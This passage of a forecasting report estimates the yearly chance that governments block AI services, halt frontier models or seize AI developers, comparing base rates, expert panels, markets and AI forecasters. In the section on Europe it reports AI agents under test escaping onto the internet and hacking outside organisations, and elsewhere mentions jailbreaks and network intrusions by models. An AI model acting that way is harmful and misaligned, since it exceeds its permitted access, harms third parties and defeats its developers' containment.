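| 1990–1999 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
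| 2000–2009 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2020 to early October 2023 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Each method is more accurate in two of the four periods. The recent decade is the better guide if a trend continues but not if it reverses, and forecasters can't tell from the counts which will happen. Averaging the two forecasts would never be the most accurate choice, but it would avoid the largest errors. Anyone forecasting drastic action on AI has only four years of data, so they have no older period to use instead.

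#### Scoring the yearly total

Counting the events each year shows that a model's forecasts are too high or too low much sooner than checking only whether there was at least one. Suppose Ward and Beger's model had again expected five attempts in 2018. It would then have expected ten over the two years, but the lowest counts record only one. If attempts were independent and the model were right, the chance of so few would be about 1 in 2,000. Knowing only that one year had an attempt and the other didn't would be weaker evidence that the forecasts were too high.

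This test is too harsh when events cluster. If shared shocks cause many events in some years and few in others, even a calibrated model's prediction will often be far from the total. The forecaster therefore has to predict the range of likely totals as well as the average, and a model that treats countries as independent will make that range too narrow. For AI, it makes sense to score forecasts on the number of episodes as well as the number of acts, because three governments blocking the same chatbot in one week would otherwise look like a large error in the predicted rate.

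#### Forecasting a range of outcomes

In its 2023/24 prediction challenge, VIEWS asked teams to forecast a probability distribution, rather than a single number, for deaths from armed conflict in each country and month. The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, is better when a forecast puts more probability near the actual number. For a yes-or-no event, it is the same as the Brier score.

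The challenge scored each country and month separately, so a team could do well without modelling how violence in one country relates to violence in another. The probability that at least one country will see violence depends on that relationship. To test how well teams modelled it, the organisers would also have had to score worldwide quantities, such as the number of countries with any deaths in a month.

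Conformal prediction can add reliable ranges to almost any model's predictions. The forecaster measures the model's errors on past cases outside its training data, finds the size that 90% of them stay within, and adds a margin of that size on either side of each new prediction. If future cases resemble past ones, the ranges will contain the true value about 90% of the time.

That 90% is an average over all cases. When most cases are peaceful, a method could be right about nearly every country at peace, wrong about most wars, and still reach 90%. David Randahl, Jonathan Williams and Håvard Hegre address this in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* by dividing outcomes into bins, such as no deaths, a few deaths and many deaths, and calculating the margin separately for each. In tests on conflict deaths, this gave more even coverage across small and large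 conflicts, but somewhat wider ranges.

The method still assumes that the future resembles the past, an assumption that failed for coups in 2021. It also needs at least nine cases in every bin to produce a 90% range, and a bin for AI bans would contain seven. With fewer than nine, the calculation requires an error larger than any yet observed, so the range becomes infinitely wide.

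## What do expert panels, markets and AI forecasters say?

Published forecasts of government action on AI range from 4% to 78%, largely because they concern different acts, governments and periods. None covers all 193 UN members, so none directly gives the chance that at least one government will take drastic action. Human forecasters can weigh evidence, such as a minister's threats, that a model can't learn to use from only seven bans. But they make predictable mistakes about events that have many chances to happen.

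### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Its ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that by 2028 the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

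Converting these figures to yearly chances makes them easier to compare with other forecasts. Between the 2028 and 2030 dates, the chance that no restriction has happened yet falls from 75% to 50%. If the yearly chance of a restriction, given that none has happened yet, is the same in both years, it is 1 − √(0.50 ÷ 0.75), or about 18%. The first period is harder to convert because "by 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

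| Period | Yearly chance if "by" means the start of the year | Yearly chance if "by" means the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to the 2028 date | 17% | 11% |
| 2028 date to 2030 date | 18% | 18% |
| 2030 date to 2034 date | 16% | 16% |

The experts' forecast therefore implies an 11% to 17% chance that at least one of the three will restrict a release in 2027, if none has done so before then. This range is approximate because the survey asked when a restriction would happen, so the three dates are probably medians of respondents' answers, and each median may come from a different expert.

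None of the seven known AI bans would have counted, because all seven applied to products people were already using. The experts were therefore forecasting something that had not happened in the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. The Gamma-Poisson method gives such an event a 12% chance in the next year with the Jeffreys prior, and 22% with a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible. The panel's yearly chance is close to what a forecaster would get just from knowing that no such event had happened.

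Respondents who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed that AI had developed dangerous capabilities. They also pointed to the powers that the European Commission gained in August 2026 under Article 93 of the AI Act. Those who expected a late restriction argued that companies' restraint makes state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

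The experts apparently expected governments to act mostly in response to a model's abilities, before any great harm occurred. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031, far below the 50% for a restricted release by 2030.

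### The near miss

The American directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after the survey closed. It did not count because the question required a restriction on the release itself, and Anthropic had released the models three days before the directive. Oddly, a government can meet the criterion by delaying a launch for a week but not by taking a released model away from everyone for 18 days.

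OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, at the government's request, is harder to classify. The company had planned open access but let in only about 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch. The public got the model the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, which ended the limit after 13 days.

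Whether this was a government restriction depends on how voluntary OpenAI's compliance was. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, which effectively made the request a licence requirement. But the June executive order rejected mandatory licensing, and nobody has pointed to an order that OpenAI would have broken by launching on time.

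The Forecasting Research Institute said it would monitor GPT-5.6. Its next post on the panel, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers a survey that ran until 7 July and contains no ruling on the question. A "yes" would mean the panel was badly wrong, because the experts' implied rate put the chance of a qualifying restriction within 16 days of the survey's close below 1%. Even if the answer is "no", forecasters have some reason to go above the panel's figures, since the respondents answered before they could see how readily this administration would intervene.

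No later American action clearly qualifies either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, described in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers remote use of advanced chips and servers, not the release of a model. Secrecy is a harder problem. If officials used the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models to hold back a model that its developer had not yet announced, the panel's event could happen without anyone being able to resolve the question. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

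### An AI forecast of another order like June's

FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, considered a case that the panel's question left out, in which another frontier developer (such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind) receives a US government order like the June directive that restricts access to a model already in use. FutureSearch (2026) put the chance of this at 12% by the end of 2026, 20% by mid-2027 and 30% by the end of 2027.

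FutureSearch gave a low figure for 2026 because it thought Anthropic's quarrels with the administration made the company a special case, while its competitors had signed voluntary testing agreements. It expected the risk to grow later, as developers release more models that can all be jailbroken to some degree, and especially if the Senate passes the House's bill on remote access.

The numbers fit this explanation only loosely. The forecast is undated but seems to come from the second half of June 2026, because it treats the directive as still in force. If so, 12% by the end of the year equals a yearly rate of a little over 20%, compared with about 17% for the first half of 2027 and 23% for the second. So the risk FutureSearch described as suppressed in the near term is about the same per month as the risk it described as accumulating.

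By early December 2026 there was no public sign of such an order. OpenAI's limited launch doesn't count, because the government only made a request and the model was not yet in general use. If anything, the episode supports FutureSearch's argument that other developers would restrict themselves before the government forced them to. If 2026 ends without an order, FutureSearch's figures imply about a 20% chance of one in 2027, because the chance of no order falls from 88% at the end of 2026 to 70% at the end of 2027 (1 − 0.70 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.20).

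### Forecasts of a takeover

Forecasts about state control of AI developers differ far more. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy held with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. After seeing how often the government had led past innovations, such as the atomic bomb and the computer, the participants made estimates, discussed them and revised them.

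On average, the workshop's participants gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first "AIR-10", the workshop's name for a certain level of advanced AI. That figure assumes that someone in the United States reaches this level first, and does so by 2035. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The participants' average 90% interval was wide, from 11% to 61%.

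Most of the 34% is for outcomes that don't involve seizure. The participants gave 14% to a consortium led by the government, 9% to a single private contractor and 4% to a government laboratory. They gave only 4% to a nationalised company and 3% to a private company compelled by law, which need not involve the government taking control.

The 4% is a conditional forecast, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that the condition is met, which lowers it, to estimate the chance that the US government seizes an AI developer by 2035. It also leaves out any takeover of a company that doesn't go on to build AIR-10 first, so the true figure could be higher.

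Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave much higher probabilities. In September 2025, the market *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* stood at 78% for "soft" nationalisation of at least one frontier AI company by 1 January 2030, and 47% for "hard" nationalisation. The probabilities of hard nationalisation were 21% for OpenAI, 25% for Anthropic, 19% for Google DeepMind, 30% for xAI and 39% for any other frontier firm.

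These prices are at least consistent with each other. The 47% for "any company" lies between 39%, the highest price for a single company, and 80%, the probability if each company's nationalisation were independent of the others. It is close to 39%, as if traders expected a government that nationalised one developer to nationalise several. That is plausible in a national emergency, but it could also mean that few traders checked the prices against each other.

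### How much do the definitions explain?

| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds | By 2030 | 50% |
| FutureSearch | US orders a developer other than Anthropic to restrict a model in use | By end of 2027 | 30% |
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | US government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 | By 2035, if AIR-10 first arrives in the US by then | 34% |
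| Same workshop | The same, through a nationalised company | Same | 4% |
| Manifold traders | A frontier AI company undergoes "soft" nationalisation | By 1 January 2030 | 78% |
| Manifold traders | A frontier AI company undergoes "hard" nationalisation | By 1 January 2030 | 47% |

The expert panel's and FutureSearch's forecasts differ almost entirely because of their definitions and dates. For 2027 alone, the panel's 11% to 17% is close to FutureSearch's 20%, though the events they cover hardly overlap. The panel was asked only about new releases in three jurisdictions, while FutureSearch's forecast covers only models already in use and only one government, and excludes the developer that has had the worst relations with that government. Neither of the two biggest American interventions of 2026 would count as a "yes" for either forecast, unless the panel's organisers decide to count GPT-5.6.

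The chance of at least one of the two kinds of order is higher than the chance of either alone. If neither happens before 2027, the chance of at least one that year is between 20% and 37%, depending on how strongly they are linked. This range doesn't cover further orders against Anthropic's existing models, or any government outside the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

Traders and workshop participants probably disagreed about how likely a takeover was, because differences in wording can't easily explain the gap between 4% and 47%. Wording does matter. The Cairo Review warns that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it reveals, and Manifold's "soft" and "hard" prices differed by 31 points. But Manifold's price was 25% even for the hard nationalisation of Anthropic alone, by a date five years earlier than the workshop's.

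The workshop deserves more weight here than the play-money market. Traders have little reason to correct a price that won't pay out for four years when only play money is at stake, and the market's 47% is roughly what someone who knew nothing about governments would estimate. Given only that no seizure occurred between ChatGPT's release and September 2025, the Gamma-Poisson method gives a 37% chance of at least one by January 2030 with the Jeffreys prior, and about 60% with a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible.

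Forecasters can also disagree about whether something that has already happened meets a question's criteria. In July 2026, a month after President Trump signed an executive order on vetting frontier models, the crowd on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance for 2026. The forecasters evidently doubted that the order was strong enough to count. A reader who saw only the question's title and the 21% would have wrongly concluded that the U.S. had not yet acted.

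### Mistakes people make with many chances

People tend to underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on drawing marbles from bags. The first bet won if a single draw from a half-red bag came up red, a 50% chance. The second won if seven draws from a bag that was 10% red produced at least one red marble, with the marble put back each time. Most people preferred the first bet, although the second wins 52% of the time. They seem to start from the 10% and adjust upwards too little.

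The expert panel's question has the same structure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that American, British or European regulators will restrict any given frontier release, and developers release 60 such models by 2030. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one restriction would be 45%. An expert who considers the releases one at a time, and finds each restriction hard to imagine, could easily say 10%.

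Breaking the event into parts, by contrast, raises estimates. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random American's death was from natural causes. Their average answer was 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their answers added up to 73%. Naming a possibility makes it easier to picture, so it seems more likely.

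Here the larger figure was closer to the true one, about 92%, so listing possibilities can help correct underestimation. It can also lead to overestimates. A forecaster who lists privacy scandals, sexual images, hacking abilities and foreign data access, and gives each a 15% chance of causing a ban next year, reaches a combined 48% without considering why governments usually do nothing. It is safer to estimate the total first, then the parts, and explain any difference. The figures for the workshop's five kinds of project add up to exactly 34%, which suggests that its participants or organisers made the parts fit the total.

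Converting a probability to a different period can cause a more mechanical error. A forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting programme that has since closed, estimated the chance of at least one successful coup worldwide between 9 September 2024 and 9 March 2025. Successful coups had averaged 1.65 a year from 1960 to 2023. The forecaster correctly turned this into an 81% chance for a full year, then mistakenly halved it to 40% for the six months.

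The expected number of coups should be halved, not the probability. Half of 1.65 is 0.825, and 1 − e^(−0.825) is 56%. A quick check would have exposed the mistake, because two half-years with a 40% chance each give a full-year chance of only 64%, not 81%. Halving the probability causes almost no error when the yearly chance is 5%, but it causes a large error in at-least-one forecasts because their probabilities are often high.

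### How accurate are people and AI systems?

Evidence that machines can help human forecasters predates today's chatbots. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm funded in the late 2010s, teams built systems that combined human judgment with statistical models. One system, SAGE, had 1,085 users work on 398 forecasting problems over eight months. Its combined forecasts were more accurate than those of a group that worked without the machine's predictions.

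Expertise in AI may improve forecasts less than expected. In an earlier tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both were much more accurate than the public. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would progress. If the 2026 panel does too, and governments react mainly to what models can do, its forecast dates for a restricted release could be too late.

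The main ongoing comparison between human and AI forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute created. Epoch AI explains that it uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases, including ACLED, which records political violence and protests. In the first results, from 2024, leading AI models did about as well as members of the public and clearly worse than superforecasters.

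By 2026 the debate had shifted to whether AI was overtaking superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that organises many of them, disputed claims it considered exaggerated and argued that the best approach combines superforecasters with AI. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although SAGE's results also support it.

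A high rank on such a benchmark is only indirect evidence that a system can forecast drastic AI action. Some benchmark questions are generated by software from databases with long numerical records, and no such record exists for AI bans. Other questions come from markets, and a system that can see the current price can do well on them by staying close to it. It couldn't do that when forecasting whether any of 193 governments will block a chatbot in 2027, because no deep market exists on that question.

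The first deadline in FutureSearch's forecast is 31 December 2026. If no order comes by then, its 12% will get a Brier score of 0.014, while a forecast of 5% would get 0.0025. Lower scores are better, but one half-year without an order is very weak evidence that 5% was the better forecast.

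## What would an estimate look like today?

The record so far suggests about a 55% chance that some government will block a general-purpose AI service nationwide in the next twelve months, a 25% chance that one will stop a frontier model or training run, and a 4% chance that one will take over a frontier developer. These figures illustrate the method and are not precise forecasts, because they rest on only four episodes in four years. They depend more on definitions and priors than on any recent news.

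### Three questions and their counts

All three questions cover the same period, 7 December 2026 to 6 December 2027, and the same governments, the 193 UN members plus the European Commission. So does every probability below, unless stated otherwise.

| Question | What counts as "yes" | Who could do it | Episodes since November 2022 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | An order that cuts off the public across a whole country from a general-purpose AI service, for any length of time | Almost any government | 3 (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok) | 54% |
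| Halt | An order that stops a training run or a frontier model already in use | The few that host a frontier developer or its computers | 1 (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 28% |
| Takeover | The government gains most of the votes in a frontier developer, or the legal power to run it | The same few | 0 | 11% |

The last column uses the Gamma-Poisson formula with the Jeffreys prior. With four years of data and k episodes, it is

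1 − (4 ÷ 5)^(k + 0.5)

The American directive of June 2026 counts as a ban in the record of past actions because its text barred only foreigners. But the halt question depends on an action's effect, and the directive left nobody able to use either model. It therefore counts here as a halt and not as a block, so that one act doesn't raise two estimates.

A European Commission order to withdraw a chatbot would instead count as a block, because it would cut off people in 27 countries while the model kept running elsewhere.

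The takeover question is about a government *taking* control of a developer, because some governments already control one. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, which has trained a model large enough for Epoch AI's list of the biggest models. If the question were whether any government *owns* a developer of a model that large, it would already have resolved "yes".

The three Grok blocks count as one event, because blocks that copy the first can't change whether at least one government acts. The formula also doesn't need a term for governments copying a recent ban, unless Russia imposed a ban in September.

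### Did Russia block ChatGPT?

On 6 September 2026, people in 27 Russian regions began reporting that they couldn't reach ChatGPT. The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* ("Russia may have started blocking ChatGPT", 2026) describes tests that Comss, a Russian technology site, ran from five points in Russia. Each time, the connection to chatgpt.com broke during encryption setup, before the request reached OpenAI's servers. Other OpenAI addresses still worked.

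That pattern suggests that someone inside Russia cut the connection to one particular address. But the article cites no official order, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the people affected had been getting around OpenAI's restrictions. This evidence probably wouldn't be enough for a forecasting question that required an official text or reports from two international news agencies.

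The main estimate leaves out a single doubtful report of a block in Russia. Including it would make four episodes and raise the chance of a new block from 54% to 63%. If Russia confirmed the block in 2027, that would change the historical count but wouldn't resolve the question, because the block happened before the period began.

### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time.

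| Assumption | Block | Halt | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 54% | 28% | 11% |
| Prior adds nothing | 49% | 20% | 0% |
| Prior treats every rate as equally plausible | 59% | 36% | 20% |
| Record starts in December 2024 | 64% | 46% | 18% |
| Record starts in December 2015 | – | 12% | 4% |
| Narrower definition | 28% | 11% | 11% |
| Wider definition | 63% | 43% | 28% |

The narrower definition of a block requires an order to internet providers. That excludes both Italian orders, which went to the companies, and leaves only the Grok block. The narrower definition of a halt depends on the text of the order, and no case meets it. Narrowing the definition of a takeover, for example to formal nationalisation, doesn't change the count, which is already zero.

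The wider definitions are less convincing. For blocks, the wider count adds Russia. For halts, it adds the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, which OpenAI could lawfully have refused. For takeovers, it adds the Dutch intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia, so the 28% mainly illustrates the risk of choosing a reference class by its most striking member.

The start date affects each question differently. Hardly anyone used a general-purpose chatbot before ChatGPT, so starting the record of blocks in 2015 would add seven years in which there was almost nothing to block. Governments could have taken over an AI developer in those years, though, since OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Google already owned DeepMind by then. Eleven years without a takeover would be better evidence than four if governments' reasons for wanting one had stayed about the same, but they probably haven't,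 since AI mattered far less to national security in 2016.

Starting in December 2024 has the opposite problem, because with only two years of data the prior strongly affects the estimates. That is why even the chance of a takeover rises to 18%. The advantage of this start date is that it drops a year with no known bans and gives more weight to the present, when models are more capable and governments give them more attention.

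#### Splitting the question inflates the total

Asking three questions instead of one introduces an error. If the three kinds of act were independent, the main estimates would give a 71% chance of at least one, but applying the same formula once to all four episodes together gives 63%.

The difference comes from the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an episode to each estimate, so three separate estimates add one and a half. A forecaster who estimated ten kinds of drastic action separately would add five imaginary episodes to the four real ones.

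One fix is to split a single half-episode equally among the three questions, giving each a sixth of an episode. The estimates then become 51% for a block, 23% for a halt and 4% for a takeover, which again combine to 63%. The equal split is arbitrary, but a method whose total depends on how many questions the forecaster chose is hard to defend. The takeover estimate changes most because it comes entirely from the prior. At 4%, it is close to the roughly 3% that results from starting with a 50% chance that no government will ever seize a developer.

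### What has changed since the record began?

A four-year average ignores what has happened lately. The table lists the conditions most likely to matter, and which rate each one moves.

| Condition | Rate it moves | Direction | Evidence for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers, since August 2026 | Block | Up | No known use of the power to restrict a model |
| Planned EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Block | Slightly up | No earlier cases under the same law |
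| New US Congress, from January 2027 | Halt, takeover | Unclear | One leaked draft and several proposals |
| Proposed British compact | Halt | Slightly up, probably after 2027 | Almost none |
| Rising cyber capability | Halt | Up | One directive, with a disputed motive |
| Informal American control over releases | Halt | Down | One clear case |
| Talk of public stakes in AI companies | Takeover | Slightly up | Talks and opinion pieces |

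#### Europe

The European Commission can now restrict a general-purpose model across the EU, and it may soon open its first big cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or slip to January. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 prompted this, when AI agents that the companies were testing got onto the internet and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

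An investigation is still well short of a block. These two investigations concern how the companies contained their agents during tests, and blocking ChatGPT in Europe would do little about that. A fine of up to 3% of yearly sales fits the alleged failure much better. The Commission might not have jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

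Governments also face political pressure not to restrict AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that industry lobbying and fear of an American backlash have moved the EU away from safety and towards competitiveness. It also thinks that middle-sized powers are less willing to regulate strictly because they fear losing access to the best models. This reluctance should make blocks less likely outside Europe too, especially blocks of services that businesses depend on.

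The estimate barely depends on this. If the Commission has a 2% chance of blocking a general-purpose service during the twelve months, independently of everyone else, the chance of at least one block rises from 54% to 55%. At 10%, which seems high for a new power with no known use, it rises to 59%.

#### The new Congress and the British compact

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). These can embarrass a company but can't stop it from developing or releasing a model. President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

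A new law might not make halts more likely. Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill that would let the government block the release of a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bloomberg presents the bill as giving the government a power to block models, while TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) presents it as limiting that power.

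Both readings make sense. The draft would give officials a stronger legal basis than they had in June, when the Commerce Department stretched export law to cover a chatbot. It would also set a standard that the June directive might not have met, since the known evidence was a jailbreak that exposed some software flaws. Because the draft concerns releases, it might not apply to a model already in use.

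FutureSearch treats the bill to extend export controls to remote access as a reason for its forecast to rise over 2027. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January, but the margin suggests that a new House would pass it again.

Britain's plan is even slower. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. An international statement of principles could make a later halt easier to justify, but it is unlikely to cause one by December 2027. Chatham House also doubts that the United States or China would accept enforceable limits.

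#### Cyber capability and quiet control

The strongest reason to expect more halts is that models have become much better at hacking. The Associated Press reported that officials grew more concerned after Anthropic warned in 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws. The June directive followed a report about the same kind of ability. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

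Models well beyond Fable 5 came into general use in the autumn of 2026, and no government is known to have stopped one. This suggests that hacking ability alone doesn't trigger halts, but it is only weak evidence that ability has no effect. At the past rate of about 0.375 halts a year, there was an 86% chance of no halt in the five months after Commerce lifted the June controls. If rising capability had doubled that rate, the chance would still have been 73%.

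The American government may also have found an easier tool, which is to control who can use a new model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the long-term default. If it became the default anyway, officials would seldom need to order a model offline after launch.

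One directive and one request are too little evidence to show which effect is larger, so the best course is to keep the middle estimate and widen the range. Halving the underlying rate of halts gives a 16% chance of at least one halt, and doubling it gives 46%.

#### Public ownership

In June 2026, Trump said he was open to the public owning part of AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A month later, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the administration a 5% stake, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026).

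A 5% stake that a company offers is not a takeover, but it might lead to one if officials got used to treating the company as partly theirs. It might also prevent one by giving politicians something to show voters who want a share of the profits. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for going much further, but an opinion piece is poor evidence of what a government will do.

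The estimate depends more on how the question is worded than on the politics. The probability that any government will acquire any shares in a frontier developer should be far higher than 4%, since one such deal has already been discussed.

### Calm and crisis years

The estimates so far assume the coming year will be ordinary. Chatham House argues that lasting international rules for AI may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing hurts politicians more than coordinating does. The same logic should apply to emergency orders by single governments, but Chatham House doesn't estimate how often crises will occur or how strongly governments will respond.

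Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a roughly 16% chance of a major AI disaster by 2031, or 3% to 4% a year, which is a rough guide to how often crises might occur. Respondents most often expected such a disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Smaller shocks can also prompt governments to act, as Grok's images did, so suppose that the coming year has a 10% chance of being a crisis year, and that new episodes begin four times as often in a crisis year as in other years.

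For a block, the chance is 54% in a calm year and 91% in a crisis year:

0.9 × 54% + 0.1 × 91% ≈ 58%

This assumes that the past four years were all calm. If they instead included a typical number of crises, the 0.875 episodes a year estimated from the record is already an average across calm and crisis years, and the rate in calm years must be lower.

| | Block | Halt | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
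| No allowance for crises | 54% | 28% | 11% |
| The past four years were all calm | 58% | 32% | 12% |
| The past four years were average | 50% | 27% | 10% |

It is hard to say which description of the past is right. The Grok scandal and the alarm over Mythos affected several governments, but no AI accident has yet killed large numbers of people. Either way, the adjustment is far smaller than in the earlier example with 190 countries, where allowing for crisis years cut the chance of at least one block from 61% to 38%. That example combined separate probabilities for each country, whereas counting episodes already groups actions that come from the same shock, which makes most of the correction.

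The severity of a crisis also has a limited effect on the estimate. With a 10% chance of a crisis year, the chance of a halt could rise only from 28% to 36%, even if a crisis made a halt certain. Doubling the chance of a crisis year to 20% would have the same effect if governments responded as before.

### How do these compare with other forecasts?

The halt estimate is the easiest to check. FutureSearch's figures imply about a 20% chance that in 2027 the US government restricts a deployed model from a developer other than Anthropic. The halt question also covers orders against Anthropic, orders by other governments and orders to stop training. If these together had a 6% chance, independent of the rest, the total would be about 25%. This agreement is weaker evidence for the halt estimate than it looks, because FutureSearch drew heavily on the same June directive. Its figures also include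 some orders that would restrict a model without stopping it.

The expert panel's 11% to 17% for 2027 can't serve as a check, because it concerns only a model's first release.

Published forecasts of takeovers differ widely. The workshop's forecast was a 4% chance of a nationalised company by 2035, or less than 0.5% a year, but it covers only the US and only the first company to reach a certain level of AI. In September 2025, Manifold's forecast was a 47% chance of "hard" nationalisation by January 2030, or about 14% a year. The main estimate of 11% a year is close to Manifold's, but probably only because neither draws on much besides the lack of any takeover so far. Sharing the prior gives 4% a year, which falls between the two forecasts and is easier to defend.

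No published forecast covers nationwide blocks by all governments, so nobody else has checked the estimate that is based on the most episodes.

### The three estimates

Each middle figure below is a judgement that starts from the calculations. For a block, 55% is the main estimate of 54%, raised slightly for the Commission's new powers and lowered slightly because the prior is inflated. For a halt, 25% lies between the main estimate and the estimate with a shared prior, and assumes that the effects of better hacking and quieter government control roughly cancel out. For a takeover, the 4% comes from the shared prior alone.

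The chance of at least one of the three acts is about 68% if they are independent. It can't be below 55%, the chance of a block, or above 84%, the sum of the three chances. It is probably a little under 68% because the acts share causes. For example, a serious cyberattack by an AI system could lead one government to block a service and another to halt a model.

The ranges come from changing one assumption at a time, and changing two can move the estimate outside them. For example, going by the text of the June directive and also starting the record in 2015 gives a 4% chance of a halt. The takeover range excludes the 0% produced by a prior that adds nothing, because four years without a takeover can't show that one is impossible. Its lower end uses a prior equivalent to half an episode in 20 years.

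| Question, 7 December 2026 to 6 December 2027 | Range | Middle figure | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one government blocks a general-purpose AI service nationwide | 28% to 64% | 55% | Whether orders to the company count, or only orders to internet providers |
| At least one government stops a deployed frontier model or a training run | 11% to 46% | 25% | Whether the June 2026 directive counts as a halt |
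| At least one government takes control of a frontier developer | 2% to 20% | 4% | The prior, because there are no past cases |
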